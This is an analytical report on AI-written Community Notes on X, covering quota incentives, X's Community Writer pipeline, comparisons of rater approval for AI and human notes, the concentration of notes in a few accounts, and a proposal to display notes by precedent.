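X lets AI writers submit more notes a day if they have a higher hit rate. It calculates this rate by subtracting the number of notes that raters found unhelpful from the number they found helpful and dividing by the total, leaving out notes that hardly anyone rated. A writer with 15 helpful notes and five unhelpful ones out of 100 has a hit rate of 10% and may submit 50 notes a day. At 20%, the limit is 500. Notes written by people have an average hit rate of only 1.4%, which would limit an AI writer to about five notes a day.

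These rules reward a tool for skipping any post on which its note might fail. They also prevent it from confirming that a post is true, since AI writers can submit notes only on posts they classify as misleading, according to R Street. Human contributors do confirm claims, and in *Fact-check?*, 27.3% of the notes on posts that users had asked Grok about supported the post.

### X's own writer

X's own Community Writer is the most productive AI writer. It has the same feeds and quotas as outside developers, and its code is public. Miller and colleagues measured its work from 2 to 29 June 2026.

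First, a selection model predicts whether each post will get a helpful note from anyone. It learned from the text, age, language, views and reactions of earlier posts, and from their authors' follower counts and records of past notes. Posts likely to get a helpful note go to two versions of Grok, which search the web and X and either draft notes or decline. Other models then reject drafts that raters would probably dislike, that resemble recent failures or that rest on images the cited source does not contain. After a note is submitted, another model checks its ratings every minute and can delete it after as few as three.

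In the largest feed, the posts thinned out as follows.

| Stage | Posts | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| In the feed | 682,889 | |
| Passed by the selection model | 116,649 | 17.1% |
| Note drafted | 76,787 | 66% |
| Note submitted | 8,981 | 11.7% |
| Note rated helpful | 946 | 10.5% |

Software therefore dropped 98.7% of these posts before any rater saw a note from the Community Writer. Some got another chance. As more users request a note on a post, the post moves to a smaller feed, and X turns off the selection model for the smallest feed.

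The selection model discards 83% of the posts in the largest feed. Most of them probably needed no note, but some did. The feed contained 73.4% of the posts that had helpful human-written notes, and 55.8% were left after selection, so the model removed about a quarter of the posts in the feed that had such notes.

The Community Writer does very well by other measures. It wrote 41% of all proposed notes on X and 52% of the helpful ones. Its notes received 55% of the views of helpful notes and used 22% of the ratings. When it and another writer both proposed a note on a post, its note came first 60% of the time. X displayed 86% more helpful notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier, just before AI writers arrived.

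Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% only from people. Miller and colleagues take the 42% to mean that people saw the AI's note, liked it and decided not to write another. Some contributors probably did, but others may never have seen the post, and the figures do not show how many were in each group.

### Claims on which the parties divide

A model that selects posts by how likely raters are to agree on a note could miss the claims that divide the parties most. If raters never agreed on past notes about stolen votes, a model trained on their ratings may give the next post on the subject a low score, however false it is. This would be a feedback loop like the one described earlier for journalists' choices, but driven by raters' disagreements instead of editors' habits.

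Raters sometimes fail to agree about plainly false election claims. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts on X said that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late update. DiResta reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that X displayed none of the about fifty notes written to correct this. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) adds that both people and AI writers had submitted notes about the claim. DiResta, who has studied election rumours for years, later built an AI writer for the midterms and so has a stake in how X treats such notes.

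A note's failure to be displayed is also weak evidence that the post was accurate. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* used GPT-5.4 mini to score posts from 0 to 1 for how misleading they were. Posts with displayed notes averaged 0.73, and posts whose notes still needed ratings averaged 0.72. A model trained to treat the second group as poor candidates for notes will learn to skip many misleading posts.

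The think tank R Street analysed 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, using keywords in the notes to identify their topics. Its figures seem at first to be evidence against the idea that AI writers neglect politics.

| Share of notes displayed | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| All notes | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Political notes | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| Notes on war and conflict | 13.2% | 7.1% |

Raters do approve political notes written by AI. Approval rates for political notes are below average for both AI and human writers, but the gap is smaller for AI. These rates are shares of the notes written, so they don't measure how many of the false claims in circulation get corrected. Suppose people write notes on 600 false political posts and raters approve 6%, which corrects 36 posts. An AI writer picks the 150 most promising posts and raters approve 16% of its notes, which corrects 24. The AI writer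 has a higher approval rate but leaves more false posts uncorrected. A selective tool would produce numbers like R Street's whether or not it avoided the hardest claims.

The daily limit on notes gives an AI writer another reason to avoid politics. R Street's figures put the hit rate at 18% for all AI notes and 15.8% for political ones. If a writer's hit rate fell from 18% to 15.8%, its limit would drop from 380 notes a day to 248.

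Political posts probably attract many requests for notes, and *Request a Note* suggests that requests draw human writers towards politics. If requests also put more political posts in AI writers' feeds, they could partly offset the selection model's tendency to avoid politics.

Miller and colleagues compare AI and human notes across ten topics, which Grok assigned. On most posts where AI notes succeeded, no person had proposed a note, while human notes often did well on subjects that moved fast or required more background knowledge. The comparison covers only posts that received a helpful note, so if the selection model had dropped every post about the Los Angeles votes, those posts would not appear in it. The fall from 73.4% to 55.8% is similarly limited, because it covers only posts on which raters agreed.

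It is well established that notes on divisive claims often fail to appear, but the idea that X's selection model makes this worse is still an inference. X has published the code for training the model, and some developers have access to the largest feed, so outsiders could run the kind of blind audit suggested earlier and compare how many check-worthy posts the model drops by party and topic.

### What raters think of AI notes

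The most careful comparison of AI and human notes comes from Li and Bakker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They built an AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It used Grok to gather evidence and GPT-5 mini to decide whether a post needed a note and, if so, to write one. It wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same set of posts. Together, the notes received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

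Raters of all political leanings preferred the AI's notes. The table gives the average share of ratings that were "helpful".

| Raters | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

The AI's advantage was about 11 points on the left, 13 in the centre and 6 on the right. Raters credited AI notes with good sources more often than human notes, and called them argumentative or biased less often. They marked both kinds as incorrect about equally often. Raters could see which notes came from AI, so the label may have influenced their ratings in either direction.

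Yet X displayed 13.1% of the AI's notes, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this largely to timing. The tool had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The AI's notes had a median of 22 ratings, while the human notes had 51. Under the formula above, a note with the same underlying rating as Note A would score 0.43 with 51 ratings, enough to be displayed, but only 0.36 with 22.

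Li and Bakker then compared only notes written within an hour of each other on the same post. X displayed 21.6% of the AI notes and 22.8% of the human notes, a difference well within chance for about 400 notes. When people rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post, they rated the two equally in 71% of cases, the AI note higher in 15.8% and the human note higher in 13.2%.

If AI and human notes do about equally well on the same post, much of the gap between 15.8% and 5.7% in R Street's figures for political notes may come from which posts the AI writers chose. Better wording could also explain some of it, since raters in both studies found AI notes less biased. Li and Bakker's result comes from one tool and covers all topics, so it cannot show how much of the political gap each cause explains.

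Both studies found that AI tools sometimes write notes that readers consider unnecessary. Among people who did not find a note fully helpful, 36.6% said the AI's note was not needed, compared with 25.7% for human notes, often because the tool had corrected a joke or an opinion. In R Street's data, the most common complaint about AI notes was that they were not needed. One AI writer identified where a meme character came from but failed to recognize the post as a joke. A politician's sarcasm or exaggeration could cause the same mistake.

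Li and Bakker tested their own tool, and they thank three members of X's Community Notes team, all previous co-authors, for discussions. But they released the code and reported the lower display rate alongside the better ratings. R Street uses its results to argue against European-style platform regulation and for keeping American platforms' protection from liability. That is a reason to treat its policy conclusions with more caution than its counts, which anyone can reproduce from X's public data.

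A note can mislead even if raters never approve it. In October 2025 an AI writer proposed a note wrongly saying that a new MSNBC video of crowds at a Boston protest was from 2017. X's rating system kept the note from being displayed publicly, but screenshots reached a large audience and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). The AI writer later submitted a correction.

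AI writers also depend on people to establish the facts. R Street found that the AI writers often cited Reuters, the BBC and fact-checkers such as Snopes and PolitiFact. DiResta, who approves every note before her tool submits it, says that state and local government websites frequently block automated visitors. The tool then has to wait for a journalist to publish what an election official has already posted, and on election day a rumour could spread before that happens.

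### Half the notes from eight accounts

Even before AI began writing notes, a minority of contributors wrote most of the helpful ones. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) counted about 40,000 people who wrote at least one note a month, and found that the top 1% of authors had written 36% of the helpful notes since 2024.

A few AI accounts have come to write a large share of the programme's visible notes. Eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of visible notes each day in the autumn of 2025, according to CJR. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3%, Indicator reported. Alexios Mantzarlis, who wrote the Indicator report, had already described the programme as in decline, but the count comes from public data. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, replied that the growing number of AI notes on display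 shows how much people value them.

Indicator described the accounts as anonymous, but DiResta reported in October that X runs the six that dominate the programme. This fits the paper by Miller and colleagues, in which the Community Writer operates several accounts and produces 52% of helpful notes. X therefore writes most of the helpful notes on its own platform, using a model made under the same owner.

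Users make the final decision about which notes appear, as X says, but they can only approve notes that someone has written. If X told the Community Writer to skip posts about one candidate in the week before an election, every note that raters saw could still be accurate. Other writers might not fill the gap in time. X releases the public data with a two-day delay, and outsiders would notice the gap there only if they were counting notes by candidate.

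### Fewer human notes after Grok

People began writing fewer notes before X allowed AI to write them. In a working paper reported by Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used data from the three months before Grok's public account arrived on X to predict how the programme would have developed without it. In the three months after it arrived, requests for notes, active contributors, notes written and ratings were all significantly lower than predicted.

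The fall is real, but Grok may not have caused all of it. Three months is a short time to project a trend from, and those months included the start of a new American presidency, when interest in political posts was probably unusually high. Renault and colleagues, who studied the requests to Grok, saw a similar drop in proposed notes. They say their data do not show what caused the drop, but they suspect that chatbots replace notes more than they supplement them.

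Of the 29,294 posts that users asked about in *Fact-check?*, only 3.3% had a displayed note when the researchers collected the data, and those notes typically appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. This scarcity and delay help explain why someone would ask Grok instead. But if users who would once have requested or written a note now accept Grok's reply instead, the post's wider audience loses a correction.

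AI writers do not seem to have had the same effect, at least at first. R Street found that people wrote a fairly steady 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month between September 2025 and March 2026, while AI output grew from 93 notes a month to about 8,000. Those figures end before the Community Writer became dominant. People whose first note becomes visible are much more likely to write another, according to research that Laprevotte cites, so a tool that usually writes a note before they do could discourage newcomers.

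A shortage of raters would be more serious than a shortage of human authors, because X can use AI to write more notes but still relies on people to rate them. R Street has proposed adding AI raters that represent different political views. That would ease a shortage, but AI would then both write notes and help decide which ones voters see.

### Publishing notes by precedent

In November 2026 Laprevotte, a researcher at Harvard who hopes to work with X's team on the idea, proposed a way to display more notes without asking for more ratings. X would display a new note if the evidence from its raters was at least as strong as the evidence for at least five notes it had already displayed, on any subject.

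For each side of the political divide, the rule measures the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of ratings, and the number of ratings from people far from the centre. A new note has to match or beat each of the five earlier notes on all eight measures. Suppose one earlier note had support of 3 from the left and 2 from the right, with opposition of 0.5 from each. A new note with support of 4 from the left and 2.5 from the right, and the same opposition, matches or beats it on those measures. A note with support of 10 from the left and 1 from the right does not, because extra support from one side cannot make up for a lack of it from the other. The rule also blocks a note if raters rejected an earlier one with evidence at least as strong. Finally, the new note must still pass after one more strongly negative rating.

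Laprevotte tested the rule on 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. It would have displayed 75.4% of the notes that X did, plus 35,945 others. Where both displayed a note, the new rule did so a median of 0.9 hours earlier. To judge quality, Laprevotte used ratings that X collects by showing notes to users at random. These raters found the additional notes helpful 85.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for all the notes X displayed.

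The rule would mainly help notes like Note A, which both sides like but too few people have rated. It would help the Los Angeles notes less if one side strongly opposed them. It would still let some contested notes through, because X's main scoring program had firmly rejected 12,898 of the additional notes, and R Street describes that status as a sign of one-sided support. Laprevotte does not report how many were political.

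Faster publication also has risks during a campaign. About a third of the additional notes would no longer have met the standard by the time X fixed their status, two weeks after they were written. X could keep checking them and remove those that fell short, but by then the election might be over. The rule would also make it harder for campaign volunteers to suppress a correction of their own candidate, but easier to attach a misleading one to an opponent's post. In simulations, a single established account could block 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4% under X's current system, but five accounts working together could get 17.7% of their chosen notes displayed, up from 4.0%.
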